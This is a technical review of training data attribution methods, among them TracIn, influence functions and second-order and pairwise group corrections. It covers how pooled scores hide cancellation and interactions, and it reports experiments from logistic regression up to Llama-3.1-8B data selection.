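# Grouped training data attribution: scoring parameter blocks, sets of examples and stretches of training

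## Influence as a sum over examples, parameters and training steps

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a trained model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internals of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The uses they list for attribution include detecting test questions that leaked into the training set and diagnosing failures without retraining. A developer who finds a malicious behaviour in one model could also use the attribution results to filter the next model's training data.

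A complete account of how training shaped a large model would score every combination of training example, parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and training step, which is far too many scores to store. Researchers therefore score groups, such as all the documents from one source, one layer of the network or one stretch of training. Scoring groups takes fewer resources, but a group score can hide large differences among the group's members. Both effects follow from the way influence adds up during training.

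A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network in steps. Each step computes the loss, a single number that measures the model's error on a small batch of examples. It also computes the gradient, which has one entry per parameter giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The step then subtracts from each parameter its gradient entry times a small number, the learning rate. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at some step. The query is the model behaviour that a researcher wants to explain, usually the loss on one test example or a set of them.

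### One step of training

Suppose a batch holds B examples and the learning rate is η. Write G(i, p, t) for entry p of the gradient of example i's loss at step t, and Q(p, t) for the same entry of the query's gradient. SGD moves parameter p by −(η/B) times the sum of G(i, p, t) over the batch. If the step is short, the query loss changes by roughly Q(p, t) times that movement, added up over all the parameters. The fall in the query loss is therefore a double sum, over examples and over parameters, and each term in it is one contribution:

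C(i, p, t) = (η / B) × Q(p, t) × G(i, p, t)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of two, a query gradient of 3 and an example gradient of 4, the contribution is 0.6. It is positive when the two gradients have the same sign, because learning from the example then also lowers the query loss, and negative when their signs differ.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived this expression, already summed over parameters, for a method they called TracIn. They began with an exact version for training on one example at a time, in which each example receives the whole fall in query loss at the steps that use it, and the scores of all examples add up to the total fall over training. They saw no obvious way to divide a step's loss change exactly among the examples in a batch, but the approximation gives each example a share. They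 called examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

On a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in query loss at each step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found that the estimate's relative error on GPT-2 was generally below 10%, and below 4% with a second-order term, which also captures interactions between examples. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, found the straight-line estimate often inaccurate because the loss curves within a step. They therefore also evaluated the gradient at the middle and end of each step, and subdivided further until the accumulated error over a whole run was below 1%. These findings are compatible, since small errors at each step can add up over thousands of steps.

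Wang and colleagues derived the same formula from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Each player receives a weighted average of what it adds to every possible subset of the others. Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever other examples share its batch, so its Shapley value at a step is its gradient product with the query. This gives some support for treating the sum as a fair division, but not for treating it as a prediction of what would happen if the example were absent.

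### The size of the table

The contributions from a whole training run form a table indexed by example, parameter and step. Summing over any index gives a group score. Summing over all parameters and steps gives one number per example, the TracIn score. Summing over examples gives one number per parameter and step. Lan and colleagues used numbers of this second kind, with the loss on the whole training set as the query, and summed them over layers or over training steps. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one here, so a negative value means that a parameter helped. The parameter index can also stand for directions of movement in weight space instead of single weights. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the change in one example's loss this way to locate where a particular improvement took place.

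Nobody stores the full table because it would be too large. A model with a billion weights might train for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,000 examples. An example contributes only at the steps whose batch contains it, so each step fills 1,000 × 1,000,000,000 cells, and the whole run fills 10¹⁷. Each query needs its own table, which at four bytes per number would take 400 petabytes, compared with four gigabytes for the model itself.

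Software avoids most of this by summing terms before storing them. The sum over parameters is a dot product of two gradients, and the sum over examples in a batch is the batch gradient, which training computes anyway. The sum over steps has no such shortcut, because both gradients change as the model learns. It also requires the query gradient at every step, so the query must be chosen before training begins. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) identifies this as a key limitation of Wang and colleagues' approach. Pruthi and colleagues had avoided it by saving checkpoints and later computing the gradient products only at those checkpoints, which introduces a further approximation.

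The formula also assumes plain SGD, but most large models now train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. Under AdamW, an example's gradient therefore continues to affect the parameters in later steps. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) recovers an additive first-order sum for Adam, a related optimiser, by replacing each example's raw gradient with that example's update direction.

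### The influence function

The influence function is an older approach that does not use the individual training steps. It estimates, without retraining, how the query would change if an example's weight in training changed slightly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the robust statistics of the 1970s.

Its derivation starts from a model whose training has finished at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Now give example i a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts to a nearby point at which the gradient of the training loss and the extra pull εG(i) cancel out. Over a short distance, the gradient of the training loss changes by H times the shift, where H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of second derivatives of the training loss. Setting H × shift + εG(i) to zero gives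 a shift of −εH⁻¹G(i). Multiplying by the query gradient Q then gives the effect on the query, and the query loss falls by about ε times

influence of example i = Qᵀ × H⁻¹ × G(i)

Many papers write the formula with a minus sign, because they track the rise in the loss instead of the fall. Removing one of n equally weighted examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the formula predicts that the query loss will rise by the influence divided by n.

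The inverse curvature accounts for how easily the parameters move. Where the training loss rises steeply in every direction, giving one example more weight barely shifts the parameters, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, but where the loss is flat, the same extra weight shifts them a long way. The result is again a sum over examples. It also splits over parameters, though less cleanly than the SGD sum, because H⁻¹ mixes parameters together. A common remedy is to ignore the curvature between layers. The sum no longer has a step index, so it doesn't show when in training an example mattered.

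For the billion-weight model, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate it. A more basic problem is that the formula's assumptions often fail, because trained networks rarely sit exactly at a minimum and H often has no stable inverse. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice for these reasons, and describe a reformulation that Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022. Starting from the trained weights, it finds the weights that best respond to the extra emphasis on example i while keeping both the weights and the model's predictions close to where they were. The resulting formula has the same three factors, but replaces H with a substitute that always has an inverse. The result describes a small adjustment to an existing model, which may differ from the result of training a new one from scratch.

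### Pooling, restriction and what a total conceals

Pooling and restriction are the two basic ways to shrink the table. Pooling adds the contributions of a group's members and keeps only the total. Restriction computes scores from some blocks, examples or steps and ignores the rest. A parameter block here means any set of weights scored together, such as a layer, and a window is a stretch of training steps. Pruthi and colleagues used both methods together on the image dataset CIFAR-10. They restricted the calculation to the network's last layer and every thirtieth checkpoint, and pooled the remaining contributions into one score per example.

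A researcher can also keep a separate score for each group. For example, a researcher who reports one number per layer combines the scores of the weights within each layer but not across layers, so any disagreement between the layers' scores remains visible.

The differences are easier to see in a small table with two examples (a and b), two parameter blocks (1 and 2) and two windows. The units are arbitrary, and positive numbers represent contributions that lower the query loss.

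| Window | a, block 1 | a, block 2 | b, block 1 | b, block 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +3 | 0 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Late | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | −3 | 0 | +1 |

The total is +1. Summing over blocks and windows gives +4 for example a and −3 for example b. Summing over examples and windows gives −1 for block 1 and +2 for block 2, and the two windows total +1 and 0. Using only block 2 gives +2 for a and 0 for b, so b appears harmless although its full score is −3. The block 2 scores also don't add up to the actual change in the query loss, which removes a simple check on the calculation.

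Pooling has a different problem, cancellation, in which positive and negative contributions offset each other inside a total. In the early window, block 1 contains the two largest early contributions in the table, +3 from a and −3 from b. They sum to 0, so a reader who saw only the total might conclude that nothing happened there. The late window also totals 0, although three of its four cells are active.

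Nor can anyone work backwards from the totals to the members, as a second table shows.

| Window | a, block 1 | a, block 2 | b, block 1 | b, block 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | +3 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Late | +2 | −1 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | −3 | 0 | +1 |

Every total for a single example, block or window matches the first table, as does every total for a pair of them, such as example a in the early window (+3 in both) or block 1 in the late window (−1 in both). But all eight cells differ, and block 1 really is inactive in the early window now. The totals give only seven independent equations for the eight unknown cells. In a table with n examples, P parameters and T steps, the same kinds of totals can leave (n − 1)(P − 1)(T − 1) numbers undetermined, which is nearly all of them.

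Cancellation on this scale occurs in real networks. Lan and colleagues found that in an average step of training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD, only 50.66% of the parameters with any effect lowered the training loss, and the rest raised it. Most individual weights lowered the loss at about half of the steps and raised it at the others. These effects largely cancelled, and learning was the small net decrease that remained. The study used small image classifiers and measured effects on the whole training loss, so the exact share may well differ for a language model and a single test example.

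Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, measured cancellation across examples. For a given set of weights, they added up the sizes of the gradients from all training examples, multiplied by the learning rate, and divided by the distance the weights moved. A large ratio means that the examples' gradients were large but mostly cancelled out. In a small text classifier, the ratio was 16,789 for the bias parameters (constants that a layer adds to its output) and 2,555 for the other weights. The classifier had 102 biases among some 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings, but the biases' summed gradients were slightly larger than those of all the remaining weights together. Leaving the biases out of the calculation improved the scores. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute that a high ratio shows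 that a layer is a poor source of scores, but they share the concern that averaging over layers lets opposed contributions offset each other and can mask what an example did.

Totals over time have the same weakness. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a toy network on a hierarchy of living things. The example "dog" improved the network's performance on "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but worsened it later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. A single score for the whole run would combine these opposing effects.

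### Testing scores by retraining

The standard test of an attribution score is to remove the data, train again and measure the query. For a set of examples, Koh and colleagues define the actual effect as the query's value after retraining without the set, minus its value after training on everything. This is the leave-group-out effect, or the leave-one-out effect when the set is a single example. The usual prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores, which ignores interactions between the examples.

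Researchers then compare predicted and measured effects, most often by Spearman rank correlation. They rank the examples or groups by predicted effect and by measured effect, then correlate the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The measure ignores scale, so predictions that are all half the true size still score 1. This makes it more useful for finding the most influential examples than for estimating how much the loss would change.

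Retraining has its own problems as a standard of accuracy. Two runs on the same data produce different models because the data order and other random choices differ. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that removing one example among billions is unlikely to produce a statistically significant change, so the leave-one-out effect may be ill-defined. Measuring this effect also requires training at least one new model per example. Yeh and colleagues removed several high-scoring examples at a time and averaged over repeated runs. Pruthi and colleagues pointed out that deleting one of two duplicate examples may change nothing, even if the two together matter a great deal.

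Partly because of the expense, some studies use an indirect test. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranked all images by their influence on their own loss. They reasoned that the model learns a wrong label almost entirely from the mislabelled image itself. The first fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for a third method. This shows that the scores are useful for cleaning data, but it is weaker evidence that they measure one example's effect on another, which is what most queries concern.

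Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed most of the randomness from the test. They deleted one example from one step, replayed the rest of the run with the same batches in the same order, and measured the difference in the final query loss. The replay also shows why a contribution differs from a removal effect. C(i, p, t) records the change in query loss at the step itself. Deleting the example displaces the parameters slightly, so every later step starts from a different place and may enlarge or shrink the displacement. On models trained with AdamW, Deng and colleagues compared two methods that carry the displacement forward to the end of the run. The existing method assumes SGD and, for each later step, multiplies the displacement by one minus the learning rate times the curvature at that step. Their new method uses AdamW's update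 rule, so it also tracks how the deletion changes the optimiser's running averages and, through them, later parameter updates. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
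| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the formula to the optimiser improved the scores in every setting, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for most of the models. Larger steps make the linear approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps, so scores for examples from early in a run are the least reliable. For the billion-parameter Llama model at its highest learning rate, even with the matched formula, the scores ranked individual examples only slightly better than chance.

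## From 2019: whether summed scores predict the effect of removing a group

Adding up the members' influence scores to predict a group's effect assumes that the model's result on the query keeps changing at its initial rate as the group's weight in training falls to zero. The members' initial rates add up because they are all computed from the same trained model with the same curvature. Software can therefore score any group by adding its members' existing scores, or save time by computing one gradient for the whole group.

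The effects of retraining don't add in this way. After the first few removals, the model has changed and fewer examples remain to constrain it, so the next removal has a different effect. Suppose a one-parameter model predicts the average of its ten training values. Eight are 0 and two are 10, so it predicts 2. The influence function estimates that removing one of the 10s changes the prediction by (2 − 10)/10 = −0.8, and that removing both changes it by −1.6. Retraining without one of them changes the prediction by −0.89, and retraining without both changes it by −2.

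The sum is therefore wrong for two reasons. Each separate score is slightly too small in magnitude, −0.8 instead of −0.89. Even the exact separate effects add up to only −1.78, and the group's effect minus this sum is the interaction, −0.22.

### Retraining tests on logistic regression

Koh and colleagues measured these errors on real data in 2019. They used logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, and regularised it by penalising large weights. Its training loss has a single minimum, so the assumptions behind the influence function hold. The five datasets covered hospital readmissions (20,000 training examples), spam (4,137), object recognition (1,800), handwritten digits (55,000) and sentences that may describe a chemical causing a disease (24,177).

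For each dataset, the researchers built 1,700 groups, or slightly fewer for the digits, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose removal would change the model a lot. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of examples with similar features or gradients, and some came from a single class. Most consisted of examples that all strongly influenced one test example in the same direction. The researchers also included random groups for comparison, then retrained the model once without each group.

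They compared the predicted and actual effects on three queries: the model's output on a test example, its loss on that example, and its loss on the removed examples. The last query changes with the group, so its influence isn't a sum of fixed scores and needs a separate calculation. The Spearman rank correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The predicted effects usually had the right sign, but their sizes were often far off. They were usually too small, except when removing the group was predicted to lower the test loss. Stronger regularisation generally raised the correlation.

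Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arose naturally. In the chemical and disease data, 28 heuristic rules had supplied the labels, and the examples labelled by each rule formed a group. A rule's influence correlated with how many examples it labelled but not with how often its labels were correct. This was partly because each rule could output only one of the two labels, so removing a rule that labelled many examples shifted the class balance.

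The second case was MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs written with the help of 380 crowdworkers. A model must decide whether the two sentences in a pair agree, contradict each other or do neither. The predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's examples had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker contributed 35,000 examples and had a negative total influence. It is unclear whether those examples hurt the model. According to the paper's main text, removing them made test performance worse, but according to its appendix, the worker lowered performance on many genres.

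The worker's examples also had a positive influence on fiction and a negative influence on many other genres, which partly cancelled out in the worker's total. Most workers showed a similar split between two sets of genres. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 50.4% on a three-way choice.

These results are for linear models, and the paper left open whether they would hold for neural networks. Later tests on neural networks, described below, found much weaker correlations.

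### How removing a group weakens the curvature

To study the errors, Koh and colleagues used a more accurate estimate, the one-step Newton approximation. Newton's method looks for a minimum of the loss by fitting a quadratic function to it at the current weights and moving to that function's minimum. To estimate the effect of a removal, the approximation takes one such step from the old weights, using the loss on the remaining data only.

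Write G(S) for the sum of the group's gradients and H(S) for the sum of its members' curvature matrices. If H is the curvature of the summed training loss instead of the average, the two estimates of how far the weights move are

influence function: shift = H⁻¹ × G(S)

Newton step: shift = (H − H(S))⁻¹ × G(S)

Multiplying either shift by the query gradient gives a predicted effect, but this multiplication is exact only if the query is linear in the weights. Both formulas use the same pull, G(S). The influence function keeps the removed examples' curvature in the calculation, while the Newton step takes it out. The Newton step therefore needs a new inverse for every group, but the influence function can use one inverse for all groups. For linear regression with squared error, the Newton step gives exactly the retrained weights. In the logistic regression experiments, it came close to the retrained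 result on most datasets, with larger errors on the hospital data.

The difference is easiest to calculate when the group consists of m identical copies of one example and the query is the model's linear output on a test example. Each copy adds curvature only in the direction of its own input x. If k is the second derivative of the example's loss with respect to the model's output, define

c = k × xᵀH⁻¹x

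Removing the copies leaves the curvature H − mk·xxᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by H⁻¹x gives (1 − mc)x, so its inverse sends x to H⁻¹x/(1 − mc). The Newton estimate is therefore the summed influence divided by 1 − mc. Here mc can be read as the share of the curvature in the direction H⁻¹x that the copies supply.

Adding copies works the other way. The new examples bring curvature with them, so the same algebra gives a factor of 1/(1 + mc). With c = 0.09 the factors are:

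| Number of copies | Factor when removing them | Factor when adding them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.53 |

For a single copy, the score is nearly right. Ten copies together supply 90% of the curvature in their direction, so removing them all moves the model ten times as far as the influence function predicts. The summed scores miss this because each is computed with the other nine copies still present. If ten such copies are added instead, each increases the curvature and so reduces how far the model moves, and the sum is nearly twice the actual effect.

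This is why, as Koh and colleagues point out, summed scores tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group and overestimate the effect of adding one. In the averaging model, each value supplies a tenth of the curvature. Removing the two 10s therefore multiplies the predicted −1.6 by 1/(1 − 0.2), which gives the correct change of −2. Adding two more 10s multiplies the predicted +1.6 by 1/(1 + 0.2), which gives the correct change of +1.33.

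Underestimation can change the ranking of groups because their correction factors can differ greatly. A group with a summed score of 5 and a factor of 1.1 has an effect of 5.5, while one with a score of 1 and a factor of 10 has an effect of 10. Koh and colleagues built a small dataset of repeated points on two perpendicular axes in which the factors grew at different rates, so a low predicted effect did not mean a low Newton estimate.

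Their theory bounds the factor for identical copies by 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the unregularised training loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the regularisation. In the experiments λ was small compared with σ, so the bound allowed far more disagreement than the researchers observed. They could not fully explain the high correlations on real data.

### Groups whose predicted effect has the wrong sign

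In a mixed group, the summed score can have the wrong sign, which is a worse error than misranking the group. Suppose a group contains ten copies of example a, whose influence scores sum to −1, and one copy of example b, whose score is +2. Both examples have c = 0.09, and they affect separate parameters. The summed score is +1. The correction multiplies a's part by 10 and b's part by 1.1, so the actual effect in a linear regression is −10 + 2.2 = −7.8. A researcher using the sum would expect the query to rise, but it falls.

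Koh and colleagues built a less tidy example from 120 points drawn from two overlapping clusters in 60 dimensions, with very weak regularisation. For every pair of training points, they calculated the weight shifts predicted by the influence function and by the Newton step. They kept the 120 pairs with the largest angles between the two shifts, then solved for a test point on which the two methods' predictions were nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the two predictions had opposite signs. The researchers compared the two estimates with each other, not with the results of retraining. The example shows that the high correlations are not guaranteed, but because they deliberately searched for bad cases, it is weak evidence of how often the signs differ on ordinary data.

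### Failures when choosing the most influential subset

Adding scores is riskier when the researcher uses them to choose the group than when the group is fixed in advance. Researchers often want to find the k training examples whose removal would change the query most, for example to check whether a scientific conclusion depends on a handful of observations. Testing every subset is impractical, so the standard method scores each example once and takes the k with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this method can fail even in linear regression.

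The ranking can be wrong even for single examples. In linear regression, c is called leverage, and the exact effect of removing one example is its influence score divided by 1 − c. An unusual example with high leverage can therefore have the largest effect without having the largest score. Dividing every score by 1 − c corrects for this and takes little computation.

Ranking by these exact effects can still fail, in two ways. Hu and colleagues call the first amplification. If one copy of an example has a removal effect of 1, then removing all m copies has an effect of

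m(1 − c)/(1 − mc)

With c = 0.09, if removing one copy has an effect of 1, removing all ten has an effect of 91. For ten copies of another example, with a leverage of 0.01 and an individual removal effect of 2, removing all ten has an effect of only 22. A ranking by individual effects would place the second cluster higher because each of its members scores twice as high, even though removing the first cluster has about four times the effect.

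The second failure is cancellation between removals, where taking out two examples changes the query less than taking out one of them. For two examples i and j with exact separate effects A(i) and A(j), Hu and colleagues' formula for the joint effect is

[(1 − cᵢ)(1 − cⱼ)(A(i) + A(j)) + cᵢⱼX] / [(1 − cᵢ)(1 − cⱼ) − cᵢⱼ²]

Here cᵢⱼ is the cross-leverage, which measures how much the two examples constrain the same directions. X combines each example's prediction error with the other's effect on the query. When cᵢⱼ is zero, the formula reduces to the sum of the separate effects.

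If two examples each have a leverage of 0.4, their cross-leverage is −0.3 and X is 1.1, their separate effects are about 1.67 and 0.17, but their joint effect is about 1.22. Removing only the second example raises the query slightly, but removing it after the first lowers the query by about 0.44. Choosing the two examples with the highest positive separate effects would select this pair, which raises the query less than removing the first example alone.

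One remedy is to refit the model and recalculate the scores after each removal, which Hu and colleagues credit to Kuschnig and colleagues (2021). In the cancellation case, the second example's new score is negative, so the procedure does not select it. Hu and colleagues proved that refitting finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. In their tests on a regression task, a tabular classification task and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, refitting selected subsets with larger average effects than the one-pass ranking did at every subset size.

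Refitting doesn't solve amplification. In the example with two clusters, the algorithm first removes a member of the wrong cluster, because that cluster's members have larger individual effects, and it cannot undo that choice. It also has to train a new model for each removal. Neural network results vary randomly between training runs, so the researchers averaged over five models, which requires five times as much training.

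Huang and colleagues studied the same problem independently in *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* (2025). According to Hu and colleagues, the paper analyses the additive assumption and the refitting procedure in linear regression by comparing exact formulas for the approximations with the actual effects of removal.

The choice of query can also make additive scores useless. If the query is the training loss, its gradient is zero at the minimum, so every example's influence score is zero. Removing examples still moves the model away from that minimum and raises the loss on the original training set, but a first-order score does not capture this increase.

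### Correcting for the lost training curvature

Koh and colleagues trace the main errors in the summed score to two sources. The first is that removing the group also removes its contribution to the curvature of the training loss. The second is the curvature of the query loss, which means that the query loss doesn't change linearly with the weights. Later methods have tried to correct each source of error.

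Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, addressed the training curvature. For a group that is a small fraction of the data, their estimate of the shift is approximately

H⁻¹G(S) + H⁻¹H(S)H⁻¹G(S)

The first term is the usual sum. The second estimates how the shift grows because removing the group also removes its curvature. H(S) and G(S) are both sums over the group, so their product contains a term for every pair of members. Each term describes how losing one member's curvature changes the effect of another's gradient. The full formula also increases the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight the same, which matters for large groups. It requires one extra multiplication by a curvature matrix, but no new inverse.

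These are the first two terms of an infinite series for the Newton step, so the correction works best when the group's share of the curvature is small. In the example with identical copies, it replaces the factor 1/(1 − mc) with 1 + mc, which gives 1.09 instead of 1.10 for one copy, but 1.9 instead of 10 for ten copies.

Basu and colleagues compared the old and new scores with the results of retraining, mainly on logistic regression. They used a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points and the MNIST handwritten digits, and removed between 1.6% and 60% of the training examples. They measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which tests for a linear relationship rather than comparing ranks. The correction made little difference for small random groups. It improved the correlation on MNIST by more than 40% for almost all random groups above 36% of the data, and by at least 15% for groups drawn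 from a single class.

The method did not carry over to neural networks. On a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, both the summed score and the corrected one underestimated the effect of removing a group, and neither correlated significantly with the effect measured by retraining. The corrected score was only marginally better. A neural network's curvature matrix can have negative eigenvalues, so Basu and colleagues had to add a constant to its diagonal before inverting it.

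They also used the formula to search for influential groups and found groups that scored higher than those chosen by a simple ranking. However, they judged the groups by the same second-order score that guided the search, so this is weak evidence that removing the groups would have a larger effect.

### A pairwise term from the query's curvature

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a correction for the second part of the error. It kept the first-order estimate of how the weights move but used a more accurate estimate of how the query responds.

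The derivation takes three steps. First, for a shift δ in the weights, approximate the change in the query by its slope and curvature:

change in query ≈ Qᵀδ + ½ δᵀKδ

where Q is the query's gradient and K is its matrix of second derivatives. Second, write u(i) = H⁻¹G(i) for the movement associated with example i, with H now the curvature of the average training loss. The influence function estimates that removing group S from N training examples shifts the weights by the sum of its u(i), divided by N. Third, substitute this sum for δ:

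effect of removing S ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Qᵀu(i) + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ u(i)ᵀKu(j)

The first part is the usual additive score. In the second, each product u(i)ᵀKu(j) involves examples i and j. Terms with i = j correct the members' separate effects. Terms with i ≠ j estimate the interaction, and each pair appears twice, which cancels the factor of one half. A group of 400 has 79,800 distinct pairs, but the program can add the 400 vectors and multiply the sum by K once instead of computing each pair separately.

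The pair term for a query that curves upwards is positive when the two examples move the model in similar directions and negative when they move it in opposite ones. Suppose that adding either of two identical examples lowers the query loss by 1 to first order, and that each product, divided by N², equals 0.4. Adding one then lowers the loss by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Adding both lowers it by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, less than the 1.6 given by summing their separate effects. When the examples are removed, the first-order part changes sign but the second-order part does not. Removing one raises the loss by 1.2, and removing both raises it by 2.8, more than the summed 2.4. The curvature of the query produces the same contrast between addition and removal as the curvature of the training loss.

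It also explains the exception in Koh and colleagues' results. When the summed scores predict a drop in test loss, the positive curvature term offsets part of that drop, so the sum no longer tends to understate the size of the effect.

For two-class logistic regression, Heo and colleagues showed that the pair term equals the product of the two examples' prediction errors times a measure of how similar their inputs are. Two similar examples with the same label have errors of the same sign, so the term is positive and adding both is partly redundant. If their labels differ, the term is negative and the pair lowers the loss by more than their separate effects combined. This fits the familiar idea that a classifier learns its boundary from similar examples on opposite sides of it.

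Heo and colleagues tested the score on six combinations of dataset and model. They trained logistic regression on MNIST, small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and two regression tasks (concrete strength and Parkinson's disease), and ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they removed 50 different groups of 400 examples (100 for the small concrete dataset), retrained from scratch after each removal and measured the change in average test loss. For the neural networks, they approximated the training curvature with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices.

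The additive score's rank correlation ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. The new score had the highest correlation in all six combinations, beating the additive score by up to 0.67. Summed scores from TracIn and TRAK, another attribution method, performed about as well as the additive influence score. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results. Combining the two corrections either made little difference to the new score or made it much worse.

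Heo and colleagues chose groups on which additive scores were likely to fail. Each group was one randomly chosen training example plus the examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own. Such groups have many aligned pairs, which is where the new term should help most. The gain could be much smaller for a random group or a varied collection, such as everything from one website. Koh and colleagues had also used similar groups and still found high correlations, but they worked with linear models and ranked groups of many different sizes together.

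The correction also still uses the first-order estimate of how far the weights move. If the query is a linear output instead of a loss, K is zero, the pair term disappears and the estimate is the additive sum again. The correction therefore doesn't reduce the tenfold error for identical copies or the errors in Hu and colleagues' examples of amplification and cancellation, which all use linear queries. Basu and colleagues' term addresses the error in estimating the weights' movement but appears unreliable on neural networks. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the way such networks respond to changes in the data. The trained weights may not vary smoothly as examples are down-weighted, which makes a second-order estimate of their movement unstable.

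### Choosing training data for Llama-3.1-8B

Interactions also matter when a developer chooses data to add. The examples with the highest individual scores are often similar, so choosing by rank alone may select near duplicates. Heo and colleagues chose examples one at a time. At each step, they scored every remaining candidate by adding its first-order score, its pair terms with the examples already chosen and a correction for its own size. This penalized candidates that resembled the examples already chosen.

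On small image networks, the examples ranked highest by the additive method came mostly from a few classes, and models trained on them performed worse than models trained on random selections. The method with pair terms selected about as even a mix of classes as random selection did, and led to a lower test loss.

The larger test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and a pool of about 270,000 instructions with responses. Heo and colleagues first trained the model on 13,534 random examples and calculated scores from that checkpoint. For each of seven tasks, they then selected 13,534 examples, 5% of the pool, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The additive method was the same, with the same checkpoint and gradients, except that it left out the interactions. The task scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

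| Task | Random choice | Additive scores | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (commonsense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 |
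| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 |

Half of the average gain over additive scores comes from GSM8K, where the additive selection did very badly, but the pair terms helped on every task. Two methods that looked for text similar to the target task scored higher on GSM8K, at about 58. The whole procedure took 31 GPU-hours, including roughly 50 seconds per task for the extra selection step.

This is good evidence that accounting for redundancy improves data selection, but weaker evidence that the formula predicts the size of a group's effect in a large model. The formula estimates the result of adding a few examples to an existing checkpoint's training data. In the experiment, the selected set was as large as the checkpoint's whole training set, and the final model trained on that set alone.

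### Interactions missing from individual scores

Because of these interactions, scores for individual examples are not always enough to work out a group's effect. Ten identical examples with c = 0.09 can each have an exact removal effect of 1, and so can ten unrelated examples, but removing all ten has an effect of 91 in the first case and 10 in the second. The two lists of scores are identical, so the difference is already missing before the scores are pooled. Retraining without the whole group reveals the difference, but not which members were responsible.

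Pair terms supply part of the missing information, but a group of three or more can also have effects that don't appear in any pair of its members. Capturing every effect would require measuring each subset separately, and even ten examples have 1,023 non-empty subsets.

Hu and colleagues see a related problem in the linear datamodeling score, a popular test of attribution methods. The test adds up individual scores to predict the results of training on different subsets, then measures how well the predictions match the actual results. A method could do well either because its attributions are accurate or because its scores happen to suit an additive prediction. Heo and colleagues make a similar comparison with retraining, but their group predictions can include interactions.

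## From 2020: dividing training into checkpoints, segments and stages

Summing over every training step takes a lot of computation, so researchers either sample the run at a few saved checkpoints or divide it into segments and treat each one as uniform. Both approaches usually produce one total per example, which doesn't show when the example mattered. More recent work measures influence separately at different times.

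### TracIn at saved checkpoints

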